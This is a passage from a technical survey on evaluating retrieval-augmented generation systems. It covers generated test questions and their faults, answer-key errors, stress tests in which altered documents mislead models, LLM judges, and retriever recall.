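| Distracting | The question about France's capital, after a remark that Italy is beautiful | Generator, retriever, rewriter |
| Out of scope | What are hemoglobin levels? | Generator, retriever, rewriter |
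| Situational | The question about France's capital, after the user mentions planning a European trip | Generator |
| Double | What is the capital and the population of France? | Generator, rewriter |
| Conversational | A message asking about France, then "What is its capital city?" | Rewriter |

The rewriter turns the user's message into a better search query, and the router directs or filters messages according to what the user wants. If a system does well on simple questions but badly on double and conversational ones, the rewriter is a likely cause. Other patterns are harder to interpret, because six of the seven question types test the generator.

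The labels can also be misleading. The example labeled "complex" is a two-hop question, so it also tests the retriever. Giskard's *RAGET Testset Generation*, an older guide, gives a "simple" question about which countries a customer can track shipments to. The answer combines one document on shipping destinations with another on tracking numbers.

A distracting question is most useful when the system is also asked the plain version. If a system can name the capital of France but fails when the question begins with a remark about Italy, the remark probably caused the failure. Comparing average scores for distracting and plain questions gives much weaker evidence when the questions are about different facts. In Giskard's sample code, a test has 60 questions, with eight or nine of each type, so a single failure changes the score for a type by more than 11 percentage points.

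RAGET's report sorts failures by topic and question type, so a tester can then generate more questions in the categories where the system did worst.

### Finding parts of a collection that no question reaches

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, describe a loop that responds to what the retriever returns instead of to wrong answers. For a set of questions T, their measure is

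coverage(T) = chunks retrieved for at least one question in T / all chunks in the collection.

If every question retrieves the same three chunks from a collection of 100, coverage is 3%, even if all the answers are correct. The program runs the questions it has, lists the chunks the retriever has never returned, and has a language model write new questions from those chunks. It needs no answer key, and it repeats these steps until it reaches a target or uses up its budget.

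On medical records and financial documents, this method reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times as fast as choosing questions at random. It also scored 10% to 25% higher on a measure of how early a test reveals distinct retrieval faults. Coverage doesn't show whether the retriever returned the right chunks, so finding those faults still required known evidence. But a chunk that the retriever never returns, even for questions written from it, is worth examining. It may be boilerplate, or it may contain information that users can't reach.

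### Questions with several right answers

Some of the failures that *RAG-TESTER* reports are probably faults in the questions. For the question about New Mexico, the answer key gives $6.2 million for conservation projects and $31 million for a federal program. The system gave two other amounts, for livestock water and brush control. The retrieved text confirms at least the first, and the question doesn't specify which amounts to give. Another question asks for "a key recommendation" on conflict models. The system gave a recommendation that appears almost word for word in the retrieved text, but the key has a different one.

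Brehme and Jatowt try to avoid this by rejecting any question whose source text supports more than one answer. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps ambiguous questions and lists all the right answers. Each question starts as a series of operations on Wikidata, such as finding a film's cast, keeping the people who have won an award, or taking the items that two lists share. A program runs the operations to get the answers, and a language model turns the operations into an ordinary question.

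One question is which genres *Americano* and *Sleepless in Seattle* share. The program finds each film's genres and keeps those on both lists. *Americano* could refer to either of two films, so the program does this once for each. The answer is drama for the 1916 film and romantic comedy for the 2011 one, and a complete response gives both.

The dataset has 3,600 questions, half of them with an ambiguous name. The ambiguous questions have an average of 3.3 interpretations. Ji and colleagues gave ten models a tool for searching Wikipedia, and GPT-5 did best:

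| Questions | Precision | Recall | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an ambiguous name | 93% | 71% | 21% |
| With an ambiguous name | 91% | 48% | 13% |

Most of what GPT-5 listed was correct, but it left out many answers. In 71% of its failures, some of the missing answers never appeared in the documents it retrieved. Asking it to work out a question's possible meanings before searching raised its recall on ambiguous questions by 13 percentage points.

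The last column of the table is less reliable because a single error in a long answer key makes an exact match impossible for a correct system. For example, one published question asks which actors have starred in films by both Martin Scorsese and Quentin Tarantino, but the printed key omits Samuel L. Jackson, who was in *Goodfellas* and *Pulp Fiction*. When people checked a sample of the questions without ambiguous names, they judged about 92% of the listed answers correct. These questions average 8.8 answers, so if errors were independent, only about 46% of the keys would be entirely right (0.916^8.8). The true figure is probably higher, since errors are likely to cluster in the same questions, but even a perfect system would score well below 100%.

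Grammar can make a question ambiguous, just as names can. *MARCH* also includes questions whose grammar allows two readings, each of which leads a system to different evidence. In "the wife of the composer who died in 1911", for instance, "who died in 1911" could describe either the wife or the composer. A tester also has to decide how a system should respond to an ambiguous question. Peng and colleagues' test rewards asking which meaning the user intended, while Ji and colleagues' test rewards listing the answers for every meaning.

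### How selection concentrates errors

Even a small share of faulty questions can become a large share of the failures. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key. A system that answers 80% of the other 950 correctly fails 190 of them. It also appears to fail all 50 faulty ones, assuming it never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the tester keeps only the 240 questions that the system appears to fail, about 21% of them are faulty.

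If e is the share of questions with a wrong key and a is the system's accuracy on the rest, the faulty share of the kept questions is

e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − a)].

The better the system, the worse the problem:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Real failures | False failures | Faulty share of kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

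A test writer who wants questions that challenge the best current systems will therefore collect mostly faulty ones unless the original error rate is very low. Grading errors also raise the faulty share. If the grader wrongly rejects 3% of the 760 correct answers in the first row, that adds about 23 false failures and brings the share to 28%.

The false alarms in *RAG-TESTER* show a similar effect. Four larger language models reviewed a sample of 382 flagged failures, and their judgments suggest that about one in five flagged failures is a false alarm. These false alarms make up only about 5.6% of all tests. The best system, which used GPT-4.1 Mini, failed 16.9% of its tests. If false alarms also made up 5.6% of this system's tests, they would account for a third of its failures.

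Altering questions can also make them ambiguous. The loop keeps any change that leads to a failure, whether it made the question harder or only vaguer. A question writer that learns from earlier successes may therefore learn to write ambiguous questions.

### Rechecking failures and changing systems

The most direct remedy is to recheck every failure before keeping the question. In the first row of the table, this means checking 240 questions instead of 1,000. If the check removes 80% of the faulty questions and mistakenly removes 5% of the sound ones, the faulty share falls from 21% to 5% for the system with 80% accuracy, and from 51% to 18% for the one with 95%. For the system with 99% accuracy, more than half of the remaining questions would still be faulty, so testing a more accurate system requires a more accurate check.

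Rechecking only the failures is enough for building a set of hard questions, but it biases an estimate of accuracy. It corrects errors in the answer key that caused the system's right answers to be marked wrong, but misses errors that match the system's own mistakes. A tester who wants to measure accuracy should also check a sample of the passes.

Running the system again can remove chance failures, but it can also increase the share of faulty questions. Suppose the system gets 90 of the 190 sound questions right half the time, and the tester keeps only the questions it fails on two more runs. About 122 sound questions remain. All 50 faulty questions also remain, because a correct answer never matches a wrong key, so the faulty share rises from 21% to 29%.

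Another remedy is to select questions with one system and test a different one. The system used for selection scores 0 on the kept questions by construction, so its score is meaningless and can't be compared fairly with another system's. Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time and their failures are independent. If the first selects the questions, the second would get 152 of the 190 sound questions right and score 63% on the full 240, although the two are equally accurate.

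A third system should therefore select the questions, and it should have little in common with the systems being compared. If it shares a retriever with one of them, that system will probably fail many of the same questions. Using a third system doesn't fix wrong answer keys. Even a perfect system could score at most 79% on the 240 questions, so the tester still has to recheck the answer keys.

### Altering the documents instead

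A tester can also keep a question that is known to be sound and change the documents. In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) compare a system's answers before and after such a change. If the change adds irrelevant text, the answer should stay the same. If it updates a fact, the answer should change, and if it removes the evidence, the system should decline to answer. This method needs no answer key, but a system that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass the test with irrelevant text.

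One study defined 11 kinds of change and produced over 28,000 altered versions from five datasets. The systems broke the expected relation in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some changes altered the documents before indexing, and others altered the text after retrieval. The two approaches found mostly different faults, so changing only the retrieved text would miss many problems that begin with the retriever. Retrieving more chunks, using a stronger generator or reordering the results fixed 43% of the faults the researchers tried to repair.

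Two tests with almost the same name measure how systems respond when documents contain false information. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a plausible wrong answer. They tested fifteen systems on questions from HotpotQA and two trivia sets, TriviaQA-RC and SearchQA. Each system answered first without documents and then with the altered passage. The misleading rate is the share of its initially correct answers that changed to the planted wrong answer.

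They also varied the instructions. The strict version tells the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seem mistaken. The soft version tells it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents contradict well-known facts. In one case, Llama 3 8B correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without documents. Given an altered passage, it kept this answer under the soft instructions but switched to "Uncharted" under the strict ones. The average misleading rates were:

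| Systems | TriviaQA-RC, strict | TriviaQA-RC, soft | HotpotQA, strict | HotpotQA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models available through an API, including GPT-5.6 | 22% | 10% | 26% | 12% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37% | 25% | 43% | 25% |
| Four models trained as search agents | 48% | 38% | 50% | 40% |

The soft rates measure error better, because a model that repeats a false document under the strict instructions is following them. The search agents were misled most often even under the soft instructions, perhaps because their training rewards relying on retrieved text. However, each system was tested on a different set of questions, because the set included only those it could already answer from memory, so differences between systems may partly reflect the questions.

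Zhou and colleagues tested two small models on 500 questions and found that strict instructions raised the misleading rate by 14 percentage points for one model and 10 for the other. The strict instructions did little to help the models correct their own mistakes. When the models had been wrong without documents and then received accurate ones, they gave the right answer 70% to 73% of the time under either set of instructions.

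We can infer little about private collections from these results. A model that hasn't learned a firm's contracts in training can't recognize a false date in one of them, and would probably repeat it at much higher rates than these.

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, damaged a whole collection. They started with 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and had a language model turn each into a short reference article that states the answer. The model then made 12 damaged versions of every article, using four kinds of damage at three levels of severity. This gave 182,546 documents. For each of 700 questions, the systems retrieved five documents from a chosen part of the collection. Accuracy, averaged over the three levels, was:

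| Documents searched | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% | 77% | 83% | 42% |
| Undamaged | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Right answer replaced with a wrong one | 52% | 75% | 50% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong answer asserted to create a contradiction | 51% | 89% | 65% | 42% | 32% |
| Errors in numbers | 92% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 89% |
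| Content replaced with uninformative filler | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| All versions mixed | 82% | 95% | 91% | 82% | 75% |

The five systems perform almost equally well with undamaged documents, but their scores differ widely when the documents contain false answers. Accuracy without documents doesn't predict which system will do best on these false answers. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly without documents than Claude Opus 4.6, but scored 45 percentage points lower when the documents gave a wrong answer. Opus could have scored higher partly because another Claude model wrote the damaged documents.

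Many of Yang and colleagues' filler documents probably still gave away the answer. Llama scored 94% with the filler and 42% without documents, but the two scores should have been close if the filler contained no useful information. Yang and colleagues instead conclude that models can easily ignore filler.

Also, many of the damaged documents in the mixed collection still support the right answer. About 79% of the documents retrieved from the collection were damaged versions, but half of the 12 versions have only number errors or filler, which seldom hide the right answer. If all 12 were equally likely to be retrieved, about 60% of the retrieved documents would still have supported the right answer. Controlling how many of the five documents are false would show how much false evidence each system can withstand.

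## Checking generated questions

A generated question can be faulty in several ways. The documents may not contain the answer, the answer key may be wrong, a second answer may be just as good, or a system may need less evidence than the test lists. Brehme and Jatowt looked for all four faults by hand in 200 questions that had passed TRIAD's automatic checks, 100 from each source text:

| | HotpotQA's text | MuSiQue's text |
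|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the documents | about 90% | about 90% |
| Correct answer key | 92% | 98% |
| Truly multi-hop | 91% | 85% |
| Only one correct answer | 92% | 92% |

They don't report how many questions were free of all four faults. If no question had more than one fault, about 65% were sound. If the faults overlapped as much as possible, the share was 90% for HotpotQA's text and 85% for MuSiQue's.

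*DocSkill* (2026) presents 60,000 questions about long documents in ten languages. Two annotators assessed each of 1,200 questions, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 95.3% met all four criteria, which were that the question was valid, the answer was correct, the evidence was sufficient and the question really needed more than one page.

TRIAD's checks also discard some sound questions. Brehme and Jatowt found mistakes in 3 of 20 rejections (15%) for HotpotQA's text and 2 of 20 (10%) for MuSiQue's. With only 40 cases, the true rate could be from about 5% to 25%. They accepted these mistakes deliberately, since a new draft is easy to generate and a faulty question distorts every later score.

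*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) describes the making of FRAMES, a 2024 set of 824 questions about Wikipedia articles. Krishna and colleagues first gave a language model several articles at a time and asked for questions that required all of them. The model made up more than 30% of the questions and answers, and it struggled to write questions that needed more than four articles. After Krishna and colleagues removed the invented material by hand, the same model answered only about 32% of the remaining questions correctly. They concluded that the instructions produced hard questions but the output needed too much cleaning, so they gave similar instructions to human experts.

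Newer question generators may not be much more reliable before filtering. TRIAD's checks rejected about a third of its drafts, though partly for faults other than made-up content. Annotators also had to drop 5.5% of the human-written FRAMES questions when they rechecked them after three months, because the answers were no longer true.

### Testing whether one chunk is enough

TRIAD's second check, which tests each chunk separately, takes its definition of "enough" from Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*. For a question Q and supplied text C:

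C is sufficient for Q if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C.

The definition doesn't refer to the answer key, so a tester can apply it even when the key is wrong. Text can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false, but it has to support one definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

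Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly to 93% of 115 items that people had labeled, but it may have been too strict with multi-hop questions. Joren and colleagues also ran it on 500 answerable MuSiQue questions with their paragraphs, and it judged the text insufficient for 55.4%. Some of MuSiQue's gold paragraphs lack a necessary fact. But people and current models answer most of the dataset's questions correctly from the same paragraphs, so Gemini 1.5 Pro probably rejected many texts whose gaps a person would easily fill.

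In TRIAD, this kind of strictness lets single-hop questions through, and the audit allows a rough estimate of how many. The one-chunk check rejected 97 drafts from HotpotQA's text. If 85% of those rejections were right, the check caught about 82 single-hop drafts and missed about 43 (9% of the 481 accepted questions), so it caught roughly two thirds of them. The same calculation for MuSiQue's text gives 67 caught and 72 missed, or about half caught.

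The check also accepts a question that lists three chunks but needs only two, because no single chunk is enough to answer it. *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of legal questions, uses GPT-4o to test whether any smaller combination of the evidence is enough. With n chunks there are 2^n − 2 such combinations, or 6 for three chunks and 14 for four. Usually n tests, each leaving out one chunk, are sufficient, because a combination that is enough normally stays enough when more text is added, unless the added text contradicts the rest.

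A system can also answer correctly from text that doesn't meet the definition of sufficient. In tests by Joren and colleagues, models did this 35% to 62% of the time. The correct answers came from guessing on yes/no questions, using a missing fact learned in training, or inferring a link that the text didn't state.

Tao and colleagues measured this with their evidence-removal test. On 81 selected FRAMES questions, three current models answered about 98% correctly when given all the evidence. Removing the evidence for one step prevented a correct answer in only 7% to 8% of cases. FRAMES doesn't label its steps, so a language model inferred them, and some of the inferred steps may not have been necessary. Even so, careful human writing evidently didn't ensure that current models need every document.

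### What the judges' scores measure

Shen and colleagues also had their five LLM judges rate questions from human-made datasets:

| Bridge questions from | Judged multi-hop | Quality, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| HopWeaver with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4% | 4.27 |
| HotpotQA | 92.8% | 4.23 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 92.8% | 4.04 |
| MuSiQue | 91.2% | 3.78 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that HopWeaver's questions are as good as human-made ones or better, but the judges' scores are poor evidence that a system can't take a shortcut. The judges ranked MuSiQue last on both measures, although it resists shortcuts better than HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its awkward wording probably lowered its quality score, since the criteria include fluency and clarity. The judges also rated nearly 93% of HotpotQA's bridge questions as multi-hop, while Min and colleagues found by hand that only 27 of 100 needed both paragraphs.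 Part of that difference comes from HotpotQA's weak distractors, which don't affect a judge's assessment of the intended reasoning.

Shen and colleagues chose their judges mainly for consistency. They had nine models score the same 100 questions five times each, using a setting that minimizes randomness, and compared how much each model's scores varied. They argue that human ratings are too unstable to be the main standard. On one set of dialogue ratings, agreement between people was only 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge trained to imitate such ratings could learn their noise and biases.

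A consistent judge can still be wrong every time, though an inconsistent one is certainly bad. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five judges, gave the same verdict on every run when deciding whether questions were multi-hop, but so would a model that always answered "yes".

They also compared the judges with people. Three master's students in computer science chose the better question in each of 50 pairs, and the majority agreed with the judges on 94%. All three agreed with the judges on 62%. If each student independently agreed with probability q, then q³ = 0.62, so q is about 0.85, and the majority would agree with probability

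q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.94.

An individual student therefore probably agreed with the judges about 85% of the time, and taking a majority raised the figure to 94%.

The pairs were also relatively easy to compare, because Shen and colleagues used only those whose scores differed by more than 0.3, while HopWeaver's lead over HotpotQA is 0.04. The results support using the judges to detect large differences in quality, but the researchers didn't test small differences or ask the students to verify the answer keys.

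LLM judges do better on narrower tasks. In the FRAMES tests, a judge that compared answers with the key agreed with people 96% of the time. Identifying relevant evidence is harder, as Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in RAG Systems*, found when they gave GPT-4.1 600 gold paragraphs and 600 irrelevant ones from each dataset:

| Method | Gold paragraphs found, HotpotQA | Gold paragraphs found, MuSiQue |
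|---|---|---|
| Try to answer the question from one paragraph | 32% | 26% |
| Judge one paragraph, given the question and key | 54% | 41% |
| Judge it alongside all the other paragraphs | 76% | 52% |

A page on Tom Hanks looks irrelevant to a question about a director until the judge also sees the page on *Cast Away*. TRIAD uses a version of the third method to label extra chunks, so it probably misses many useful ones. If so, its difficulty ratings would be too high for some questions, because they depend on the number of relevant chunks.

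The first method also tests for shortcuts. Brehme and colleagues' scores for HotpotQA's bridge questions imply that about half of the gold paragraphs were enough on their own to produce the right answer. Each question has two gold paragraphs, so one was probably enough for most questions. The model's memory may have helped, and a third of the sample came from questions that HotpotQA labels easy, which are mostly single-hop.

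### Answers with and without the documents

Another way to check a set of questions is to compare a model's closed-book answers with its answers given the gold evidence. Shen and colleagues did this for 100 HopWeaver questions of each kind. These are the shares that matched the key exactly:

| Model | Bridge, closed-book | Bridge, gold evidence | Comparison, closed-book | Comparison, gold evidence |
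|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 51% | 69% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 50% | 47% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 45% | 49% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 47% | 50% | 62% |

The improvement shows that the documents help, but not that a model needs both, because a question answerable from one document would produce the same improvement.

GPT-4o may have scored 51% on bridge questions because the questions are difficult, the matching is too strict, or some of the answer keys are wrong. Differences in wording account for 18 of the 49 misses, so its real accuracy was at least 69%. Shen and colleagues attribute 29 of the others to faulty reasoning and 2 to incomplete evidence, and conclude that flawed questions rarely caused the misses.

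But their analysis has no category for a wrong answer key or a second valid answer, so they may have counted such cases as faulty reasoning. In a separate check of 100 questions written by QwQ-32B, they found problems in 8 of the reasoning paths. Six relied on information outside the listed evidence, one was ambiguous and one contained a factual error. If the 100 bridge questions had problems at a similar rate, faulty questions could explain up to about 8 of the 31 misses that weren't due to wording.

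The other models' scores suggest that the number could be higher. With the gold evidence, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Qwen3-8B by 32 percentage points on comparison questions but by only 4 on bridge questions, and chance could easily explain the 4-point gap. If difficult reasoning caused most of the misses, the weaker model should have missed many more bridge questions than GPT-4o did. Four very different models all scored between 45% and 51% on bridge questions, which looks more like a shared limit. Strict matching and wrong answer keys could each produce such a limit. Both problems are less likely with comparison questions, where the answer is usually one of two names in the question. This evidence isn't conclusive, because small models may be especially bad at comparisons.

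Examining the questions that all four models missed would help to find errors in the answer key. If several models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong. To check, someone who hasn't seen the key could answer the question from the documents.

Human-made datasets also have incomplete answer keys. *A²Search* (2025) automatically checked answers from five search models and found valid answers missing from the key for 19.7% of MuSiQue's questions, 11.1% of HotpotQA's and 8.6% of 2WikiMultiHopQA's. Strict matching is even less suitable for long answers. For *DocHop-QA* (2025), three experts answered 50 questions about scientific documents and judged 84% of them answerable, but their answers scored only 58.6 out of 100 against the key on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap.

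High scores with the gold evidence are easier to interpret than low ones. In *AgentHop*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) generated 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers and filtered them with automatic checks and seven human auditors. Given part of every gold paper, Gemini 3 Pro chose the expected option for 96% of questions with one gold paper and 97% of those with two. Few of the answer keys are therefore likely to be wrong, unless the model repeated the question writer's mistakes. Offering four options also avoids the problem of correct answers being worded differently, but it can hide a bad key that is merely the best of the four.

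### Having the question writer answer its own question

In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 language models answers and prompted them to write a question for each that had only that answer. For "488", GPT-4 wrote a question asking for the sum of the first eight prime numbers. When given its own question, it correctly answered 77. For "127 countries", Claude Opus wrote a question asking how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council, then correctly answered 188.

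Opus answered its own invalid question correctly in 33% of cases with numerical answers, so lack of knowledge can't explain all the errors. The models were much worse at writing questions for numbers than at answering them, but slightly better at writing questions for names and other text. Many of the invalid numerical questions that Balepur and colleagues sampled required several steps. They suspect that training on users' preferences taught the models to favor complicated questions, even invalid ones.

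These models had no source documents, and current models are much better at arithmetic. A question writer that copies a name from a document should make fewer such errors. The risk is greater when the answer is a total or a difference that the model has to calculate.

A tester can catch some of these errors by having the model answer each new question without seeing the key, then discarding the question if its answer differs from the key. This misses cases where the model makes the same mistake twice or interprets an ambiguous question the same way both times. It also removes sound questions that are too hard for the model. Using a different model to answer makes repeated mistakes less likely, and a person can review the disagreements instead of discarding them all.

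### What human reviewers miss

Crowd workers could probably tell whether an answer follows from the evidence, but would be much less reliable at judging whether a question is multi-hop. In tests by Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, they combined facts correctly 97% of the time but recognized that a question needed multi-hop reasoning only 67% of the time. A better way to check whether a question is multi-hop is to withhold a document and ask reviewers to answer the question, as Min and colleagues did with graduate students.

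Reviewers may also disagree. *VAKRA* (2026), which tests systems that combine document search with other tools, reports a review of 60 generated questions in each of two settings. In one setting, reviewers rated 87% of the questions as high quality but agreed with each other only 77% of the time. In the other, they rated 96% as high quality and agreed 90% of the time. The 87% figure could therefore depend considerably on how the researchers combined conflicting ratings.

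The number of questions reviewed also matters. TRIAD's 91% for multi-hop questions comes from a sample of 100, so the true rate could be from about 84% to 95%. *DocSkill*'s larger sample narrows its range to about 94% to 96%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of questions are faulty, a tester must check about 300 and find no faults. Few audits are this large, but a tester who keeps only the questions that a strong system fails needs an error rate below about 1%.

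### Do generated tests rank systems as human-written ones do?

A test with some faulty questions can still be useful for choosing between systems. Brehme and Jatowt compared seven RAG setups on TRIAD's questions and on the original datasets. Each setup differed from a standard one in a single component. Five of them varied retrieval, with these results for recall:

| Embedding model, chunks retrieved | TRIAD, HotpotQA's text | HotpotQA | TRIAD, MuSiQue's text | MuSiQue |
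|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 5 | 0.176 | 0.024 | 0.247 | 0.105 |
| BGE, 3 | 0.870 | 0.189 | 0.899 | 0.483 |
| BGE, 5 (standard) | 0.910 | 0.194 | 0.931 | 0.541 |
| Google Embedding-001, 5 | 0.950 | 0.206 | 0.946 | 0.629 |
| Google Embedding-002, 5 | 0.940 | 0.198 | 0.967 | 0.772 |

The five setups rank in the same order on TRIAD's questions as on the human-written questions from the same source. But the evidence for TRIAD's questions is far easier to find, so the differences between setups look smaller. Replacing BGE with Embedding-002 raises recall by 23 percentage points on MuSiQue and by less than 4 on TRIAD's questions from the same text.

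The gap between 0.910 and 0.194 for HotpotQA probably overstates how much easier TRIAD's questions are. Three different embedding models all score about 0.20 on HotpotQA, and retrieving five chunks instead of three barely raises the score. The answers are also only slightly better than with MiniLM, which found almost none of the evidence. Many of the gold documents may have been missing from the database, which could explain these results. The results for MuSiQue don't show this pattern, so its gap of 0.931 to 0.541 is better evidence that TRIAD's questions are easier.

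Exact matching may also distort these figures because a retriever gets no credit for useful chunks that the test doesn't list, as in HopWeaver's question about Franz Liszt. Brehme and colleagues point out that exact matching also fails when a developer splits the documents into different chunks.

TRIAD could also favor BGE, because it used BGE to find similar chunks when writing the questions. That should make those chunks easier for BGE to find again. Brehme and Jatowt argue that the matching trends make a large bias unlikely, and the shares of missed evidence support this. Replacing BGE with Embedding-002 roughly halves the share, from 46% to 23% on MuSiQue and from 6.9% to 3.3% on TRIAD's questions. If TRIAD strongly favored BGE, the improvement should have been smaller on TRIAD's questions. However, all five setups search by embeddings, so the comparison can't show whether TRIAD puts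 keyword search at a disadvantage.

The other two setups changed the generator. GPT-5 nano gave the most correct answers on all four sets of questions, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B. Results for faithfulness, which measures whether the retrieved text supports an answer, were less consistent. All three models scored between 0.87 and 0.89 on TRIAD's questions, but ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 on HotpotQA and from 0.57 to 0.77 on MuSiQue. A test shows little about how a generator behaves without the evidence if the retriever nearly always finds it.

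van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, found a similar pattern with simpler, unfiltered questions that each came from one document. They compared rankings from generated and human-written questions on four collections using Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. For four retrieval settings, τ averaged between 0.67 and 0.84 on three measures of answer quality. Four settings make six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means the tests agree on five of them.

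When van Elburg and colleagues compared five generators instead, τ was often low and sometimes negative. GPT-4o was one of the generators and had also written the questions and answer keys, so the test may have favored its style. Brehme and Jatowt found consistent rankings of generators for correctness, but they tested only three models, too few to outweigh this result.

Questions written for a test can also differ from those that users ask. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 generated questions for a university's chatbot with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8 and included some as short as "Timetable?".

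The three retrievers found the right source in their top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions. The best was a hybrid that combined embeddings with keyword search. On the students' questions, all three fell to between 53% and 55%. The hybrid was no better there than embeddings alone and took 1.7 times as long, so a developer who relied on the generated questions would have chosen a slower system without getting better results.

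The students' questions focused on a few pages, such as the academic calendar. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5%, as high as the best retriever. These scores cover only 165 of the students' questions. The other 157 needed personal details or live data, or were too vague to match to one page, and the generated test had no such questions.

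## What the tests show about retrieval-augmented systems

A system can get a multi-hop question wrong because it never found the evidence, it misused the evidence, or the test is faulty. As *T-Search* (2026) points out, a score for the final answer doesn't distinguish between these causes. To separate them, researchers can score the retriever alone, give the generator the gold evidence, or examine the failures one by one. *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (2026) examines 100 wrong answers to HotpotQA questions and attributes about half to missing evidence.

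### Incomplete retrieval

In 2024, Tang and Yang searched MultiHop-RAG's news articles with eight embedding models, using chunks of 256 tokens. The best recall was 52% for the first four results and 67% for the first ten. Reranking the first 20 results raised these figures to 66% and 75%. With the voyage-02 model, reranking raised recall for the first four results from 46% to 66%. Much of the evidence was therefore among the first 20 results but ranked too low to reach a generator given only a few chunks.

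A single search may miss the evidence for these questions, even though they restate the claims and name the publications. One embedding has to represent a question about two to four separate claims, and it may not be close to any of them. Searching for each claim separately would probably help. The test may also underrate the retrievers, because several articles can report the same event, but only the chunks used to write the question count as correct.

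Shen and colleagues tested three retrievers on HopWeaver's questions: BM25, a standard formula for keyword scoring, and the embedding models GTE and E5. They also calculated a "Support F1", which compares the set of retrieved documents with the set of gold documents:

| Retriever | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 | Recall at 20 | Support F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.615 | 0.665 | 0.705 | 0.2217 |
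| GTE | 0.560 | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.1967 |
| E5 | 0.460 | 0.515 | 0.580 | 0.1717 |

They conclude that the retrievers can usually find individual documents but struggle to find complete sets. The low Support F1 doesn't show this. Suppose a question has two gold documents and the retriever returns ten results, h of which are gold. Precision is then h/10 and recall is h/2, so

F1 = 2h / (10 + 2) = h/6 = recall / 3.

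Each Support F1 value in the table is exactly one third of the corresponding recall at 10. Even a perfect retriever would score only 0.33, because at least eight of its ten results would count as errors. BM25's Support F1 of 0.2217 is two thirds of that maximum and provides no information beyond its recall of 0.665.

Retrievers may still have trouble finding both documents a question needs. Average recall doesn't show how often they find both, but counting the questions with both documents in the first ten results would. Retrieving more results helps little. BM25 missed 38.5% of the gold documents in its first five results and 29.5% in its first 20. A bridge question often shares few words with its second document, so that document can be far down the list.

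Wu, Liang and Li (2026), in *SAG2*, describe a retriever that addresses this. One of their examples asks which county Erik Hort's birthplace is in. A first passage gives the birthplace as Montebello, New York. The passage that places Montebello in Rockland County shares few words with the question, but it shares the name "Montebello" with the first passage. SAG2 works in three steps:

1. A BM25 search returns 100 passages.
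2. A model scores each passage by whether it supplies a fact needed for the answer.
3. The program takes distinctive words and names from the best passages and searches for other passages that contain them. It does this at most twice, and the model scores the new passages alongside the best earlier ones.

SAG2's recall at 10 was 99% on HotpotQA, 97% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 87% on MuSiQue. When a current language model, gpt-6.1-sol, could call SAG2 up to three times per question, recall on MuSiQue rose by 8.8 percentage points, to about 95%. The share of questions with all their evidence in the first ten results rose more, by 19.6 points, because a single missing passage makes a question's evidence incomplete.

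Retrieval on these three tests is therefore mostly solved, but their collections are small, with 6,000 to 12,000 passages each. On a test with 511,959 company documents, SAG2's recall at 10 was 81%. That test uses different questions, so collection size may not explain the whole gap. But Wu and colleagues also varied the size of that collection, and as it grew about 450-fold, SAG2's lead over BM25 in recall at 5 widened from 7 to 15 points. Tests on small collections may therefore understate a method's advantage on a large one, and high recall in such tests is weak evidence that recall will stay high as the collection grows.

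### Reasoning with the evidence in hand

To measure the generator separately, Tang and Yang compared answers based on six retrieved chunks with answers based on the gold evidence:

| Model | Retrieved chunks | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | 89% |
| PaLM | 47% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 44% | 57% |
| Claude 2.1 | 52% | 56% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B | 28% | 32% |

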